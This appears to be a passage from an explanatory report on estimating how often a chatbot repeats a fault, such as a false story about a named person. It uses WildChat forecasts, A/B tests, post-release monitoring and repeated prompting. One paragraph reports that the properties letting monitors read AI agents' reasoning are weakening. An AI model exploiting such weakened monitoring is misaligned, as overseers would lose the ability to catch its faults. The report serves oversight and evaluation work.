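An outside tester can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations but can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts of how often a fault occurs were off by a factor of 2.4 on average when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private data. WildChat forecasts are therefore accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but not to confirm a modest improvement.

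### Watching after release

After release, the developer can keep measuring the failure rate in real conversations. An A/B test limits the damage if the correction fails, and lets the developer compare the original and corrected models over the same days. Monitoring covers wordings and situations that no tester thought of, but it finds a failure only after the model has produced it.

Monitoring may become less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. This matters most for faults that a monitor detects by reading the model's reasoning, and less for faults such as a banned word or an outdated function, which a monitor can find without reading the reasoning.

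When a complaint concerns one person, users may ask about that person too rarely for monitoring to show whether the correction worked. If 20 people ask about Holmen in a year and none of them gets the false story, the model's true rate of producing it could still be as high as 14%. The developer would learn more by asking the model the question 3,000 times, which could be done in an afternoon.
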